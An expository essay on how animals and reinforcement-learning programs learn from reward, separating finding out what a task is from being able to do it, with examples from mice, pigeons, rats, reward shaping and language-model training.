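# Training animals and machines by reward: finding out what the task is and being able to do it

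## What a reward tells the subject and what it leaves out

Training by reward means giving an animal or a computer program food, water, money or a number after a wanted behaviour, so that the behaviour becomes more likely. Psychologists have trained animals this way for more than a century. In the machine version, called reinforcement learning, a program adjusts its behaviour to raise the total reward it receives. In both cases, the reward often trains the subject in the task and is also its only way of finding out what the task is. A low score may therefore mean that the subject didn't work out what the task was, rather than that it lacked the ability to do it.

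*Slow or sudden* (Moore and Kuchibhotla, 2022) describes training thirsty mice whose heads are held still in front of a water spout. When a mouse licks after one tone, it gets a drop of water. When it licks after a different tone, it gets no water, only a pause before the next trial. A person would need one sentence of instruction: lick after the first tone, but not after the second.

The mouse has to work out everything in that sentence and much that the sentence leaves unstated. It has to learn that the tones matter and that the hum of the equipment, the smell of the experimenter and the time since its last drink do not. It must also learn that pitch is the feature of the tones that matters, that water comes from licking and not from the whisker twitching or weight shifting it was doing at the same time, and that the pause is a penalty for the lick before it. Holding still teaches it very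 little, because it gets no water whether it wrongly ignores the first tone or correctly ignores the second.

*Task discovery* is finding out what earns the reward: which cues matter, which actions count and what the goal is. *Task solving* is carrying out the task once the subject knows what it is. For the mouse, solving includes telling the two tones apart and holding back its tongue in time.

Subjects are not told what the task is for three reasons. Animals and infants have no language in which to receive an instruction. Many learning programs receive only a picture and a score, with no input for words. *Minimally Naturalistic Artificial Intelligence* (Hansen, 2017) describes a teacher who has an intention in mind and can communicate it only indirectly, with reward as one of the means. Designers can choose to include an input for words, and Hansen cites a program that played the strategy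 game Civilization 2 with the text of the game's manual as an additional input. Finally, some testers could give instructions but withhold them because they regard discovery as part of the intelligence they want to measure.

### How much information one outcome carries

Information theory gives a rough size to the discovery problem. One bit is the information that settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 equally likely rules earns the water. Picking it out takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. An outcome with only two values, water or no water, carries on average

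H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits, where q is the probability of reward on that trial. H is largest at q = 0.5, where it equals one bit. At q = 0.1 it is 0.47, and at q = 0.01 it is 0.08. A subject that is nearly always wrong learns little from being wrong again.

The subject therefore needs at least ten trials, and it can reach that minimum only by acting, on every trial, so that half of the remaining rules predict water and half do not. A subject that tries the rules one by one, and gets water only when it hits the right one, starts with q = 0.001. Its first trial provides about 0.011 bits on average, and it needs about 500 trials to find the rule.

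Animals usually face a harder problem, since nobody gives them the list of 1,000 rules. Meister (2022), in *Learning, fast and slow*, adds that some rules seem more plausible to an animal than others before training begins. A mouse has little reason to expect juice from touching a pole with a whisker and then, a second later, sticking out its tongue to one side. Meister argues that if the mouse finds such a rule 1,000 times less plausible than a link between a food smell and food, it should require 1,000 times stronger evidence, which could explain why some training takes thousands of trials.

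I think the arithmetic here needs another step.

 

By Bayes' rule, an outcome that is twice as likely under the true rule as under its rivals doubles the odds in the rule's favour, and ten such outcomes multiply them by 1,024. A subject that starts with odds a thousand times lower therefore needs about ten extra trials if each outcome is this clear, but about 700 if each favours the rule by only 1.01 to 1. Most of the explanation must then be that each trial gives the animal weak evidence. Meister attributes this weakness to accidental coincidences that compete with the rule. In his example, a mouse feels an itch on one side three times in a row just when water appears on that side, and for a while its best theory is that the itch predicts the water. A human teacher avoids this problem by stating the rule, so that the student can ignore the coincidences.

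Meister also estimated how much animals and people learn per trial. If a subject must pair each of m situations with one of n actions, there are nᵐ possible pairings, so a perfect learner acquires m log₂ n bits. A subject that still makes errors acquires less. With two stimuli, two responses and accuracy a, it acquires 2[1 − H(a)] bits, or 0.78 bits at 85% correct. The estimates below are his or follow from his formulas and trial counts.

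| Task | Bits learned | Trials | Bits per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodent learns to freeze at a sound paired with shock | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat escapes from a puzzle box | about 8 | 5–20 successes | 0.4–1.6 |
| Mouse finds the way to water in a labyrinth | about 9 | about 10 rewards | 0.9 |
| Monkey reaches to one of eight places, 80% correct | 13.7 | 8,500 | 0.0016 |
| Mouse turns a wheel left or right depending on the side of a stimulus, 85% correct | 0.78 | 10,000 | 0.00008 |
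| Golfer places an approach shot | at least 11 | about 180,000 | 0.00006 |

The labyrinth figure comes from an experiment by Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*. Their maze forked repeatedly until it ended in 64 dead ends, one of which held a water port. Ten thirsty mice each had access to the maze alone for a night. Every mouse found the port in under 2,000 seconds, and after about ten rewards the mice were reliably making the six correct turns. They also learned from walking the corridors, so a rate close to one bit per reward does not mean that they used their rewards perfectly. The one-bit ceiling is also an average over outcomes. Finding water at one of 64 equally likely places gives six bits, while finding a dead end empty gives very little.

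A low rate of learning in the table can mean that the subject took a long time to find out what the task was, or that it knew the task and needed long practice to do it well. Rosenberg and colleagues lean toward the first explanation for the tasks they compare. They say the animals tell the stimuli apart easily and the actions come naturally, so the difficulty lies in forming the association. That explanation does not fit the golfer, who has known from her first day that the ball belongs in the hole and still learns as slowly per stroke as the mouse at its wheel.

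Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) applies the same accounting to language models, which first learn to predict text and later receive rewards for completing tasks. A reward for success or failure carries at most one bit per attempt, reached when the model succeeds half the time. If an attempt runs to 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the model gets at most 0.0001 bits per token, compared with roughly 3 bits per token late in its training on text. In an example from Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, training on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each yields at most about 320,000 bits in total.

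Such training nevertheless works, sometimes within a few dozen updates. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) offers a speculative but sensible explanation. The few bits a reward provides all concern success at the task, and a model that has read a great deal of text is already close to the behaviour that earns the reward. A program that starts from nothing has to learn everything from those few bits, so its shortage of information is severe. As with Meister's point about plausibility, the effect of a reward depends on how much of the task the subject already knows.

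### When ignorance and inability give the same score

A small model shows why a score cannot separate the two. It is an illustration and describes no particular species. On each trial a subject that does not yet know the task discovers it with probability p. Before discovery it scores at chance, c. Afterwards it scores at accuracy a. The probability that it is still in the dark after n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, so its expected accuracy is

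E(n) = c(1 − p)ⁿ + a[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ].

Suppose subjects choose between two responses, so chance accuracy is c = 0.5. On each trial, a subject that hasn't discovered the task has a probability p = 0.01 of doing so, and its accuracy afterwards is a = 0.95. After 100 trials, the probability that a subject still hasn't discovered the task is (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.366, so expected accuracy is 0.5 × 0.366 + 0.95 × 0.634, or about 0.785. A second group of subjects understands the task at once, but poor hearing limits their accuracy to 0.785. At trial 100, the two groups have the same average. Discovery and ability are confounded here, meaning that they vary together and the result can't be attributed to either alone.

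Other measurements distinguish the two groups. The simplest is each subject's own score. In the first group, about 63 subjects in 100 are working at 95% and the other 37 are guessing, so hardly any are near the average, while in the second group everyone is near it. Further training also separates the groups, since by trial 300 the first should have reached about 0.93, while the second is still at 0.785. If the subjects understand language, an experimenter can tell them the rule, which immediately raises the first group to 0.95 and does nothing for the second. Making the tones easier to tell apart immediately helps the second group, whose hearing is poor, but not the guessers in the first, who don't know that the tones matter.

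An experimenter can also teach the subject part of the task before measuring its performance. In *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*, eight mice first learned in a small 3×2 maze how a cue related to the reward. They then moved to a series of 6×6 mazes, where the researchers counted the unnecessary steps on each trip. The mice still had to learn each layout, but the earlier training made it less likely that they took unnecessary steps because they didn't understand the cue.

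The model is too simple. A subject can discover the task in parts (the mouse may learn that licking brings water long before it learns that the tones matter), and accuracy after discovery usually improves with practice. Both make a single score harder to interpret.

### Sudden learners and smooth averages

Every subject in the first group has a learning curve with one step in it, from 0.5 to 0.95. The group's average has no step at all. It rises from 0.5 to 0.68 at trial 50, 0.785 at trial 100 and 0.89 at trial 200, flattening as it goes, because different subjects make their jump at different times. The formula implies that

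E(n + 1) − E(n) = p[a − E(n)],

so the average closes 1% of its remaining distance to 0.95 on every trial. A group in which every animal improved gradually, each closing 1% of its own remaining distance per trial, would produce exactly the same curve. The average is no evidence for either story.

The psychologist William Estes warned in the 1950s that an average curve could arise from an infinite variety of individual curves. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, which discusses how people and animals learn to sort things by a rule, cites this warning and applies it to earlier graphs by the same researchers. A point on one of those graphs probably averages subjects who have found the rule with subjects who have not.

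Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam (2004) reanalysed individual learning curves from many conditioning experiments. According to Rosenberg and colleagues' summary, the results suggested that individuals usually improve in sudden steps rather than gradually. The labyrinth mice fit this reasonably well. One found the water after 75 seconds, began collecting it five times as often at 1,380 seconds, and at 2,070 seconds became five times as likely to take long direct routes to it from elsewhere in the maze. At least five of the ten thirsty mice showed a similar jump in their use of direct routes, while the others changed more gradually. People show a similar mixture. The Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection* reports on four tasks in which the group averages followed a smooth curve almost perfectly, but a smooth curve best described only 14% to 22% of the individuals.

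Harris, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, followed up the 2004 proposal and found contrary evidence by fitting curves to the trial-by-trial responses of individual rats learning to approach a food dispenser. The rats often started responding late, but their responding then increased relatively gradually. A model in which learning accumulates smoothly from the first trial, and shows in behaviour only after it passes a threshold, fitted each rat as well as the more flexible curve did. If that model is right, the rat does not discover anything when it starts to respond.

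Even a real jump in performance doesn't prove that the subject has just discovered what the task is. Rosenberg and colleagues compare their mice to a child who goes within seconds from falling off a bicycle to riding it. That child already knew what riding a bicycle was and only gained the ability to do it. Individual learning curves are valuable because they keep experimenters from inferring gradual learning from a group average, but finding out what a subject acquired at the jump requires a different measurement.

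### Knowing the task and showing it

Moore and Kuchibhotla list group averaging first among three measurement habits that make learning from reward look slower and smoother than it is. They propose aligning the animals' results by the trial at which each animal reaches a set standard, instead of by the first day of training. This requires identifying when each animal's performance changes. Software from MIT does this by finding the first trial from which one can be 95% certain that the subject performs better than chance for the rest of the experiment.

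The second habit is averaging over a session. Suppose a mouse from the model discovers the task after 37 trials of a 100-trial session. Its score for the day is 78%, so on a graph with one point per day it looks as if it has only partly learned the task. Averaging can also hide what happens between sessions. *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation* shows a smooth, S-shaped conventional curve for 20 subjects, in which the effects of the breaks between sessions can't be seen.

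The third concerns motivation. Experimenters usually restrict an animal's water so that it will work, and present trials on a fixed schedule. Early in the session the mouse is so thirsty that it licks at both tones, and later it has drunk enough to ignore both. If the two tones are equally common, a mouse that licks at both is right half the time, the same score as a mouse that has learned nothing.

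This last case fits neither discovery nor solving very well. The mouse knows the rule and can follow it, but for the moment it doesn't. Moore and Kuchibhotla describe this with a distinction from linguistics and psychology. *Competence* is what a subject knows about the task, and *performance* is what it does on a given occasion, which also depends on thirst, arousal, curiosity and the demands of the movement itself. In their example, babies do not usually reach for a hidden object until they are about eight months old, and Jean Piaget concluded that younger babies do not know that hidden objects continue to exist. Later experimenters measured looking instead of reaching. They hid an object behind a screen, lifted the screen to reveal nothing, and found that five-month-old babies looked longer when the object had unexpectedly disappeared. Piaget's test had required a movement that the younger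 babies were not making.

Curiosity can also lower a score, because a mouse that has learned a two-choice task can explore only by giving the wrong answer. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that their mice kept exploring the labyrinth all night, long after they knew the way to the water.

Competence shows only through performance, so experimenters have to choose which behaviour to record. Some take the reward away for a few trials. Others examine the licking more closely. Moore and Kuchibhotla report that in the two-tone task, mice begin to hesitate before licking at the wrong tone much earlier than they stop licking at it. A score based only on whether the mouse licked counts these hesitant licks as ordinary errors.

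## Shaping: leading an animal or a program to the task in steps

*Shaping* means rewarding successive approximations to the wanted behaviour, which lets a trainer teach an animal in steps when they cannot tell it the rule. In machine learning, the word covers extra rewards that a designer adds for partial progress.

In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), the psychologist B. F. Skinner explained how to get a hungry pigeon to peck a spot on the wall of its cage. The trainer first gives the bird food whenever it turns slightly towards the spot. Once it turns that way often, the trainer holds back the food until the bird moves towards the spot, then until it stands closer, then until it pushes its head forward. Finally, the trainer gives food only when the bird's beak touches the spot. Skinner said this usually takes two or three minutes with a bird that is already used to the cage and the food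 tray.

Waiting for the full behaviour could take far longer. Suppose the sequence has five steps and an untrained bird takes each next step on one attempt in ten. It completes the whole sequence once in 100,000 attempts, and until then its turns towards the spot earn nothing. A trainer who rewards the steps in order waits about ten attempts for each, or 50 in all, plus the repetitions that make each step reliable. The formula for the information in a yes-or-no outcome gives about 0.0002 bits for an attempt at the whole sequence and 0.47 bits for an attempt at the next step. The trainer keeps adjusting the standard so that the bird succeeds often enough for its failures to be informative.

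The peck makes shaping look more effective than it is, though, because pigeons can come to peck a key without being shaped. Fifteen years after Skinner's book, Brown and Jenkins lit a key and then delivered grain whether or not the pigeon did anything. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* recounts that 68 of their 70 birds pecked the key within 160 trials, most for the first time between trials 20 and 40. Control birds, for which the light did not signal food, did not reliably peck. The psychologist Charles Ferster, quoted in *Pigeon in a Box*, remarked that the pigeon brings a ready-made response to the laboratory. Shaping a peck therefore mainly teaches the bird where and when to make a movement it can already make.

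Laboratories now often combine the two methods. In *Systematic Analysis of Pigeons' Discrimination of Pixelated Stimuli*, the researchers lit a key for eight seconds, rewarded a peck with food at once, and gave the food anyway if the bird didn't peck. Once a bird was pecking on 80% of trials, they stopped the free food. The bird started the actual task, telling two patterns apart, only after making 80 rewarded pecks in a session.

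### Training a mouse to turn a wheel

The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups, wanted mice in different cities to perform the same decision task so that the groups could pool their brain recordings. *Standardized and reproducible measurement of decision-making in mice* (Aguillon-Rodriguez, Angelaki and colleagues, 2021) describes the training in seven laboratories in three countries. A striped patch, or grating, appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turns a wheel with its front paws to bring the patch to the centre. A correct turn earns sugar water, and a wrong one brings a burst of noise and a two-second wait.

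| Step | What changes | When |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Surgery to attach a headbar, recovery, handling, restricted water, time in the apparatus | Before training |
| Easy gratings | Only 100% and 50% contrast; a small turn moves the grating a long way; 3 microlitres per reward | From the first session |
| More effort | The same turn moves the grating half as far; the reward shrinks gradually to 1.5 microlitres | After a session of more than 200 trials |
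| Faint gratings | Contrasts of 25%, 12%, 6% and finally 0% | As accuracy improves; days 10 to 13 for a typical mouse |
| Full task | The grating favours one side by 80 to 20, and the favoured side switches without warning | After the mouse masters the basic task |

After an error on an easy grating, the software often repeats the same trial, so a mouse that always turns the wheel one way keeps getting it wrong. At 0% contrast there is no grating to see, so in the full task the mouse can do better than chance only by remembering which side has recently been more common.

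Of the 206 mice that began training, 140 learned the basic task and 98 learned the full one. The 140 that learned the basic task took an average of 18.4 days, with a standard deviation of 13.0 and a range of 3 to 59. They needed an average of 10,800 trials, with a range of about 1,000 to 43,000. The protocol suggests dropping a mouse that has not learned by day 40, which, if applied strictly, would have excluded the mouse that learned on day 59.

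Poor eyesight doesn't seem to explain the delay. Aguillon-Rodriguez and colleagues found that differences in visual sensitivity did not account for the differences in learning speed. The mice also took about 7,400 trials, roughly two-thirds of the average training, to reach 80% correct on the easy gratings. So they spent most of their training making frequent mistakes about stimuli they could probably see. This suggests that they were slow to find out what the task was, although motivation and control of the wheel could also contribute.

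Nobody has established why some mice learned so much faster than others. Aguillon-Rodriguez and colleagues suspect that some laboratories' greater experience with mice and vision research played a part. *How to Control Behavioral Studies for Rodents* suggests temperament and everyday handling, which the protocol did not fully standardise. A statistical model based on each mouse's progress in its first five sessions identified the slowest quarter with 53% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance.

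Once trained, mice from different laboratories performed very similarly. The researchers used a classifier to predict each mouse's laboratory from its accuracy, bias and contrast threshold (the faintest grating that it could reliably report). The classifier was right 12% of the time, compared with 11% expected by chance. Some of this similarity follows from the selection, because a mouse entered the comparison only after meeting limits on errors, bias and threshold. But the classifier also failed when the researchers used a looser standard, 80% correct on easy gratings with no limit on bias or threshold. Evidently, mice trained with this protocol end up performing alike even though they need very different amounts of training. Aguillon-Rodriguez and colleagues admit that they chose many of the protocol's steps by intuition: "We don't know what is crucial in these methods and what is not."

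### The wheel and the labyrinth

The labyrinth mice had no shaping. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that the mice learned ten bits from ten rewards, while a mouse at the wheel needs about 5,000 rewards to learn one bit. By that estimate, the labyrinth mice learned about 5,000 times as much per reward.

Part of the difference comes from counting only rewards. A labyrinth mouse makes about 2,000 turning decisions an hour, nearly all of them unrewarded, and can learn from each one where a corridor leads. If it learns ten bits in 2,000 decisions, it learns 0.005 bits per decision, while a wheel mouse that learns one bit in 10,000 trials learns 0.0001 bits per trial. Counting every decision therefore reduces the gap to about 50-fold, which is still large. The wheel mouse also has to meet a stricter standard that includes faint gratings.

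Both groups were laboratory mice, so a difference in general intelligence is an unlikely explanation. The labyrinth suits what mice already do. Mice that had plenty of water at home explored it as efficiently as the thirsty ones. All 19 animals had nearly identical turning habits. They seldom reversed at a junction and tended to alternate left and right turns. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that these habits may be innate, since tunnels are part of a mouse's natural surroundings. On their first trip into the maze, most of the mice reached a dead end and then took a direct path home, without having practised shorter returns. *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* reports similarly quick learning in mice with a choice of escape routes. While exploring, before anything had threatened them, they learned which route to shelter was shortest.

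A mouse in a tunnel starts with the right actions and a habit of searching, and has to find out where the water is. A mouse at the wheel starts with neither, because no natural habit links a striped patch on the left with moving its paws, and with its head fixed it can't walk over to investigate.

Still, mice do not always learn mazes quickly. In *Early Failures Benefit Subsequent Task Performance*, 14 mice took 3 to 18 days to settle on the best route through a maze with several correct routes, dead ends and barriers. The mice that explored more at the start settled sooner. A better comparison with the wheel would change one feature at a time. For instance, a freely moving mouse could respond to the same grating by walking left or right.

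### The bicycle that rode in circles

Computer programs can also fail to reach their first reward. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024) gives the distance to the goal as 1,000 metres. An untrained program that keeps falling over will almost never cover that distance by chance, so a reward given only at the goal would teach it almost nothing.

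Randløv and Alstrøm therefore added a reward for riding towards the goal, with no penalty for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point, according to a passage from their paper quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). It collected reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the other half.

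Suppose the program gets one point for each metre it moves closer to the goal. If it rides in a circle of radius 50 metres, its distance from the goal falls from 1,050 metres at the far side to 950 at the near side, then rises again. Each lap therefore earns 100 points. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points once, and ten laps earn the same. If later points count as much as earlier ones, the program should go on circling for ever. The program could balance and steer, and it had found the behaviour that the added reward encouraged, so the fault lay in that reward.

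Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add guidance without creating such a loop. The designer gives every state s (here, every position and posture of the bicycle) a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. If γ = 1 and the potential is minus the distance to the goal, the lap runs through potentials of −1,050, −1,001, −950, −1,001 and back to −1,050. The added rewards are +49, +51, −51 and −49, which sum to zero. They sum to zero on any loop, because each potential is added once and subtracted once.

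With γ below 1, the added rewards, each discounted by its delay, sum over n steps to

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

As n grows, the first term goes to zero if the potentials are bounded, leaving −Φ(s₀) whatever the program does. The individual shaping rewards can look odd. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of −1,000, the program receives +10 at every step for keeping the bicycle still, but the discounted total is 1,000, the same as for every other way of riding from that start.

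A *policy* is the rule a program uses to choose its action in each state. F shifts the value of every policy from a given state by the same amount, so it doesn't change their ranking. The theorem follows, and a policy is optimal with the added reward if and only if it is optimal without it. Near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal. When γ = 1, the proof requires that every policy reach an end and that all endings have the same potential. If their potentials differed, the program could gain by falling over close to the goal.

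The theorem does not guarantee faster learning. In simple grid worlds, Ng and colleagues cut learning time substantially with potentials that roughly estimated the remaining distance to the goal, but a misleading potential can send a program the wrong way for a long time before it recovers. The ideal potential would be the true value of each state, but a designer who knew those values would already have solved the task. If the original reward fits a goal that the designer did not intend, adding F does not correct it, because the shaped reward fits that goal equally well.

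Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, a program given these added rewards makes the same updates as a program that doesn't get them but starts with the potentials as its initial estimates. So potential-based shaping amounts to advice given before training. It partly serves the purpose an instruction would serve for a person, in a form that a program without language can use.

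Programs differ in how much of this help they need. According to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model*, researchers some 20 years after Randløv and Alstrøm used newer algorithms to train a single program to reach the target without shaping. So if a program had failed to learn the bicycle task without help in 1998, that would have been weak evidence that reward alone could not teach it.

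### A theory of how much time the steps save

The theorem concerns what a program eventually learns, while Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2024), in *Why Do Animals Need Shaping?*, study how long learning takes. They analyse a mathematical learner, the "student", which must match the choices of a fixed network, the "teacher". Each choice has two options and depends on K component rules, which they call primitives. The student has to learn the rules and how much weight to give each. It receives a reward only when it makes all T choices in an episode correctly, so at T = 8 a guessing student succeeds on average once in 256 episodes.

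Lee and colleagues compare two curricula, meaning orders of training. In the first, the student learns each rule separately, nearly to perfection, and then learns to combine them. In the second, it faces the combined task from the beginning. With the learning rates set to 1, the training times grow approximately as

- rules first: K·2^(T−2)/(T−2) + P^(2−T)/(T−1)
- combined task at once, for K = 2: [2^(T−2)/(T−2)] / [(v₁w₁)² + (v₂w₂)²].

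Here w₁ and w₂ are the correct weights, v₁ and v₂ are the student's initial weights, and P is the student's chance of a correct combined choice when it has learned the rules but not yet how to weight them. Time is the number of episodes divided by the size of the input.

With T = 8 and two rules whose correct weights are 0.126 and 0.992, a student that starts with the weights swapped has P = 0.58. Learning the rules first takes about 21 units and combining them about 4, while direct training takes about 340. If both correct weights are instead 0.707 and the student starts with them, both curricula take about 21 units, so the separate steps save nothing. The formulas are approximations and the ratio is rough, but both students have the same rules to learn, and shaping helps only the one that starts by attending to the wrong thing.

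Separate training also helped in simulations where noise disturbed weight learning, because the student dealt with only one source of uncertainty at a time.

The theory contains no animal data. Its rules are independent and add together, a large assumption for a mouse whose grip on the wheel affects everything else it does. The formulas also apply only when there are more than two choices per reward, while the mouse gets an outcome after each choice. They support the general idea that shaping helps a misdirected learner, but they can't predict how many days of wheel training it should save.

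Some newer experiments bear on that general idea without testing the predicted times. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports that neural networks given a curriculum before reinforcement learning improved most on tasks that combined simpler ones, though the comparison rests on only two curriculum conditions. The better evidence comes from people. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, asked 207 participants to sort drawings of bugs into good and bad by trial and error. One feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six of the eight bugs, and the other two were exceptions. Everyone saw each bug equally often over 240 trials, but in different orders. On a final test without feedback, the share following both the rule and its exceptions was

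- 65.3% when the exceptions came in gradually
- 44.4% when the bugs came in a mixed order
- 19.4% when the exceptions came mostly at the start.

A second experiment, with 1,027 people, varied what they expected by having some first practise on different bugs with a rule about one feature, and others with a rule that combined two. Introducing the exceptions gradually then raised the share who used the full rule by the end of training from 41.7% to 78.8% in the first group, but only from 51.4% to 73.4% in the second. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' claim that a good order helps most when the learner arrives with the wrong idea. The gradual order also put many exceptions just before the test, so some of its advantage could come from fresh memory. Rubruck and colleagues checked this in neural networks by adding a balanced final block, and most of the benefit for exceptions remained, but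 the memory explanation has not been ruled out for people.

### Whose result is it?

Rubruck and colleagues assigned people to the groups at random, so those trained in the last of those orders were no less able than the others. A researcher who had used only that order might have concluded that four in five people cannot learn a rule with two exceptions. When a subject is trained in only one sequence, the result does not separate the subject's ability from the effect of the sequence. A subject that succeeds can perform the task after that sequence, but one that fails may have failed only because the sequence was poor.

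Standardising the protocol keeps individual trainers from improvising, but it does not give every subject the same experience. Although the wheel software applies the same criteria to every mouse, a slow mouse sees thousands more easy gratings than a fast one before it moves on. The two therefore have different training histories when they are compared afterwards.

Shaping also makes brain recordings harder to interpret. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted a task without shaping partly so that they could study innate mechanisms rather than circuits created by training. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* later reported recordings from 139 mice trained on the wheel task. These recordings show how the mouse brain works on the task after weeks of shaping, but can't by themselves show how much of that activity an untrained mouse would have had. Randomly assigning animals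 to different training sequences, then testing them all on the same final task, would help to separate the effects of training from activity that was already there.

### When a trained animal stops doing what it has learned

Keller and Marian Breland, former students of Skinner, ran a business that trained animals for shows and advertisements. By 1961, when they published *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, they had worked with thousands of animals, and some of their failures did not fit the theory they had learned.

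The Brelands taught a raccoon to pick up coins and drop them into a metal box for food. It did this with one coin after some hesitation. When they required two coins, it held on to them and rubbed them together, sometimes for minutes, and dipped them into the box and pulled them out again. Raccoons handle some of their natural food in much the same way. Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank and did it eagerly at first. Over the following weeks they slowed down, dropping the coins on the way, pushing them along the ground with their snouts and tossing them in the air. One pig eventually needed about ten minutes to move four coins roughly two metres, and it no longer earned enough food in a day.

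The Brelands used the term *instinctive drift* for this gradual replacement of learned behaviour by the animal's instinctive ways of getting food. Their account consists of trainers' observations, without control groups or systematic counts, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. But the pigs had already carried coins to the bank for food many times, so they had found out what earned the reward and were able to do it. An experimenter who first saw them in the later weeks could easily have concluded that they didn't know the task or were too clumsy to do it.

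Brown and Jenkins's experiment suggests an explanation. Their pigeons pecked at a light that came before food, although the pecking earned them nothing. A pig may likewise root at a coin that regularly comes before food, as it would root at the food itself. Pecking is the response the pigeon's trainer wants, but rooting interferes with the pig's task. A hungrier pig should then do the task worse, and the Brelands reported that it did.

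## Mice, rats and ferrets tested with the reward removed

To test whether an animal knows more than its score shows, an experimenter can change the reward and watch the next few trials. The psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik did this in *Introduction and Removal of Reward, and Maze Performance in Rats* (1930). They ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with 14 choice points and counted the wrong turns. One group found food at the end every day, a second never did, and a third found food only from the eleventh day on.

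The rats that always got food made steadily fewer errors, while those that never got any improved only slightly. The third group did no better than the unfed rats for ten days. The day after these rats got their first meal in the maze, their errors dropped abruptly, to about the level of the rats that had always been fed there. They could hardly have learned 14 turns from one meal, so they must have learned most of the route while wandering the maze unfed. Psychologists call this *latent learning*, which is learning that doesn't show in behaviour until the animal has a reason to use it.

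Being lifted out of the maze may have rewarded the unfed rats, which could explain their slight improvement. It can't explain the sudden drop in the third group, because the experimenters had also lifted those rats out on the previous ten days. Before the drop, these rats knew the layout and could run it, but they had not yet found out that running it would get them food.

### Taking away the lick tube

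Kuchibhotla, Hindmarsh Sten and colleagues (2019), in *Dissociating task acquisition from expression during learning reveals latent knowledge*, uncovered hidden knowledge by removing a reward, whereas Tolman and Honzik had added one. They trained 14 thirsty mice on the two-tone task, with tones of 9.5 and 5.6 kHz. The target was the tone paired with water from the lick tube, and the foil was the other tone. As a penalty for licking after the foil, a mouse had to wait 7 to 9 seconds for the next trial, instead of 2 to 3. A lick after the target counts as a *hit* and a lick after the foil as a *false alarm*.

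Each day a mouse did about 400 *reinforced trials*, on which it could earn water. Between two blocks of these came 20 to 40 *probe trials*, which offered no reward and served only to test what the mouse knew. A motor moved the tube out of sight and out of reach of the whiskers, the tones went on as before, and the researchers recorded whether the mouse still licked. These are the average results from trials 1,500 to 2,000:

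| Block | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforced, before the probe | 91.3% | 81.9% |
| Probe, no tube | 89.1% | 15.5% |
| Reinforced, after the probe | 89.7% | 77.7% |

The mice licked at nearly everything when the tube was in place. When it was removed, they licked at the target almost as often but mostly ignored the foil. The errors returned when the tube was put back, so the improvement was not simply due to learning from one block to the next.

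Early in training, mice did not reliably lick more at the target tone than at the foil, even with the tube removed. In the first 500 trials, the seven mice that the researchers followed through training licked at 35.8% of targets and 25.1% of foils on probe trials, a difference that could be due to chance. They licked less without the tube than with it. Later they licked more at both tones, and only then stopped licking at the foil. They seem to have learned that tones go with water before they learned which tone does.

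Probe trials also teach the mice that no tube means no water. After 60 to 150 of them, spread over three to six days, the mice began to lick less at both tones. Kuchibhotla and colleagues therefore kept the probe blocks short and, when they tracked learning over time, left out the blocks after a mouse's hit rate had peaked. A poor probe score late in training could just mean that the mouse has learned not to expect water, although a good score is strong evidence that it knows the rule.

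### How far apart are the two tones for the mouse?

Hits alone can't measure learning here, since a mouse that licks at everything scores 100%. Researchers combine the two rates into a measure of sensitivity called *d′* ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms).

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A subject that responds to both stimuli at the same rate has a d′ of zero, whether that rate is high or low.

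The averages in the table give a d′ of 1.36 − 0.91, or about 0.45, for the reinforced block before the probe, and 1.23 − (−1.02), or about 2.25, for the probe block. The paper reports 0.40 and 2.46 because d′ was calculated for each mouse and then averaged. The results differ because z stretches the scale near 0 and 1. If one mouse hits 99% of targets and another 79%, their z values are 2.33 and 0.81, which average 1.57, but z of their average hit rate, 89%, is only 1.23. The same stretching pushes low false-alarm rates further below zero, so both effects raise the probe figure. On reinforced trials, hits and false alarms are both high, so both terms rise and the effects partly cancel. The false-alarm rates also varied more between mice than the hit rates did, which would explain why the paper's figure is slightly below 0.45.

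A perfect score needs a correction because z(1) is infinite. Kuchibhotla and colleagues replace a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials, and a rate of 0 with 1/(2N). A mouse that licks for all 20 targets gets a z of 1.96, while one that licks for all 200 gets 2.81. Short probe blocks therefore have a lower maximum score, which biases the comparison against the result the researchers found.

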